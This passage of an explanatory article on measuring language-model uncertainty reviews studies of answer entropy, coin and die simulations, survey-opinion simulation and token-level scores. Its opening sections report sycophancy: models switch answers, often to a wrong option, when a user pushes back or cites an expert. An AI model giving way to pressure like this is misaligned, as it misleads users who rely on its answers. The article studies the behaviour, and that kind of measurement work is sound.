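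The questions came from medicine, economics and business. They have correct answers, but Guo and colleagues counted every switch, whether or not the first answer was right, so the same method would work for questions of opinion. They sampled most models 100 times per question. In the test of pushback, the model chose among four options and then had to decide whether to keep its choice or switch to a fifth option, which was always wrong. These are the average switch rates for seven models:

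| Questions | Zero entropy before pushback | Some entropy before pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Guo and colleagues call it pure sycophancy when a model switches its answer at zero entropy, and they attribute the higher switching rate on other questions to uncertainty. The gap between the two rates varies greatly by model. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7.0% of the time at zero entropy and 77.2% of the time otherwise, but judging by the published rates, its answers varied on only about 35 questions. Olmo 3.1 32B switched at practically the same rate in both cases on business questions.

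Entropy predicted switching within most models, but the most certain models were not the least likely to switch. Gemma 3 27B was completely certain far more often than Olmo 3.1 32B on the original ten-option questions, but on medical diagnosis it switched 41% of the time, compared with 13% for Olmo. How readily a model gives way therefore depends partly on something other than its uncertainty, as one would expect if sycophancy also contributes.

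Taking uncertainty into account lowers the estimate of sycophancy, but often only slightly. Qwen 2.5 32B switched its answers on 52.3% of all the diagnosis questions and on 48.9% of those with zero entropy, where its answer had never varied. These zero-entropy questions accounted for about three quarters of its switches.

Some of those switches may not be sycophancy either. The entropies in this comparison seem to cover only the four options shown first, since they reach at most about 2 bits, the maximum for four options. A model can have low entropy over those four and still choose a fifth more often when it is offered. Suppose that with all ten options available, a model chooses E 60% of the time and A 40% of the time. If the first question omits E, the model always answers A and its entropy is zero. When the user then suggests E, the model switches to the answer it would have chosen most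 often if E had been listed from the start.

A second experiment supports this concern. Switching increased, including at zero entropy, when the suggested option was the wrong answer the model had chosen most often from the full list. Measuring entropy over all five options would better separate the two explanations.

Models were also generally more likely to switch answers when the prompt attributed the suggested answer to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists than when it only asked them to consider another option. A hidden preference for the suggested answer can't explain this difference, because the question and the suggestion were the same in both cases. But deferring to an expert can be reasonable, so even this effect isn't necessarily sycophancy.

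### Chance events

For some requests, a model should vary its answers. If many users ask it to flip a fair coin, about half should get heads, so the answer entropy should be about 1 bit. If the model always answers "heads", each response is valid on its own, and the fault shows only in the distribution of answers.

In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten requests of this kind. They sampled five responses to a plain version of each request and five to a version that specified a fair or random choice. Every response was valid, but the entropy was far from the correct value in most cases. When asked to flip a coin, both models answered "heads" all ten times, with a token probability of at least 0.998. When asked to roll a die, both answered "four" every time. In separate conversations, the models could state the correct odds.

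Asking explicitly for randomness helped in some cases. When GPT-4.1 had to pick a Shakespeare play, adding "uniformly at random" raised the token entropy from 0.89 to 2.98 bits, still well below the 5.29 bits of a uniform choice. But when DeepSeek had to pick a playing card, the same words made it more predictable, and it gave the seven of hearts with probability 0.994.

DeepSeek's die rolls don't fit its reported token probabilities. The average probability of "4" was 0.3 with the plain request and 0.593 with the fair one. With those averages, the chance of ten fours in ten rolls is at most about one in 5,600. The reported probabilities and the responses probably reflect different distributions, as with Mudgal's near-zero token entropies, so DeepSeek's other entropy figures are doubtful too. GPT-4.1's figures for the coin and the die don't conflict with its responses. Toney-Wails and Wails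 tested only these two models, and newer ones may behave differently.

For a fair coin or die, the correct distribution is the only one with the highest possible entropy, so a model that matches the entropy also matches the distribution. With an uneven target, a model can match the entropy and still be wrong. If a simulated day should be rainy 75% of the time, a model that makes it rainy 25% of the time has the right entropy, 0.81 bits, but the wrong probability of rain. For uneven targets, researchers also need to measure the distance between the model's distribution and the target.

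### Survey distributions

Simulating a survey is a task of this kind, because the target is the distribution of answers in some group of people. One can read the model's probabilities for the option letters, or ask it to state in words what percentage of the group would choose each option. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared the two approaches with real surveys, using six models and three datasets. The table gives each entropy as a fraction of its maximum:

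| Distribution | Mean normalised entropy |
|---|---|
| Model's token probabilities for the options | 0.32 |
| Human answers | 0.75 |
| Percentages the model stated | 0.85 |

The token probabilities were too concentrated and the stated percentages somewhat too even. In a separate test on the World Values Survey with three models, the two distributions had different top answers on 37% of questions. Neither was clearly better at identifying the most popular human answer. The stated percentages were better at matching the shape of the human distribution.

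Liu and colleagues interpret the stated percentages as the model's knowledge of a group and the token probabilities as its behavior. The prompts may account for part of the difference. The stated percentages come from a prompt about how a whole group would divide, while the token probabilities come from a prompt to simulate one answer, for instance from "a typical respondent from Mongolia". A typical respondent would presumably give the most common answer, so it is reasonable for the model to concentrate probability on that answer.

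An even distribution can also match a country's answers by accident. OLMo-3.1-32B's stated percentages were closer to Mongolians' answers than to those of people in 64 of the 65 other countries and regions, even though its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly, and so were the model's percentages.

To combine the strengths of both distributions, Liu and colleagues mix them:

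$$D = w\,D_{\text{token}} + (1 - w)\,D_{\text{stated}}.$$

Suppose the token probabilities for four options are 90%, 10%, 0% and 0%, and the stated percentages are 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%. With a weight of $w = 0.3$ on the token probabilities, the mixture is 48%, 31%, 14% and 7%. The first option is still the most likely, as in the token probabilities, but the rest of the probability is divided much as in the stated percentages. Liu and colleagues fit $w$ so that the mixture stays close to the stated percentages while usually keeping the model's own top answer.

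Across the six models, the share of questions on which the top answer matched the model's own rose from 71.6% for the stated percentages to 95.6% for the mixture. The match to the human answers became slightly worse, with the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) rising from 28.8% to 33.8%. The mixture's mean normalised entropy was 0.73, close to the human 0.75. This closeness is not very impressive, because mixing a distribution that is too concentrated with one that is too even tends to give an entropy somewhere in between. The mixture may be a useful estimate of public opinion, but its entropy isn't the model's answer entropy, because sampling the model repeatedly still produces the concentrated distribution.

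### What token-level scores add

Many of these experiments use the token probabilities of all the option labels, mainly to compute answer entropy quickly. The NLL of the chosen label uses only one of those probabilities.

In the larger study by Moore and colleagues, the entropies consistently followed human disagreement, but the probability of the top token did not. The negative logarithm of that probability is the NLL of a greedy one-token answer, so this is the closest available test of NLL against human disagreement. The number of options may again explain part of the result. Questions with more options tend to divide people more, and this does less to align the top option's NLL with human disagreement, because that NLL doesn't depend on how many alternatives share the remaining probability.

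Entropy over the whole vocabulary did about as well as choice entropy in that comparison, but it can be misleading. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) notes that entropy can be low simply because grammar or context leaves few possible next tokens, which is a reason to look at the answer options separately. When Moore and colleagues tested the same measures on exam questions, choice entropy was the best indicator of correctness. In one Mistral model, all the other measures showed slightly higher uncertainty on questions the model got right than on those it got wrong.

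In the smaller study, Moore and colleagues combined measures including the number of tokens needed to cover 95% of the probability and the model's own rating of its answer. The combination predicted human disagreement with a correlation of about 0.5 on questions not used to fit it. It may contain information that choice entropy lacks, but 38 questions are too few to establish that.

For moral questions, a single NLL also doesn't show why the model is certain. The answer's NLL is low whether the model has a firm moral preference or always picks the first option. Telling these apart requires at least one more response, with the options reversed. If the model explains its choice, the sequence NLL also includes the wording of the explanation.

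Token-level scores are most useful for chance events, where the correct probability of each outcome is known. A fair coin should give each result an NLL of 1 bit. Five heads in a row would be weak evidence of a biased model, since a fair coin produces them once in 32 attempts. GPT-4.1's "heads" had a probability of about 0.999, or an NLL of 0.001 bits, so one response is enough to reveal the bias. A correct NLL for one outcome doesn't always show that a model is unbiased. If a model rolls a four on a die with the correct NLL of 2.58 bits, the other five numbers could still have very unequal probabilities.
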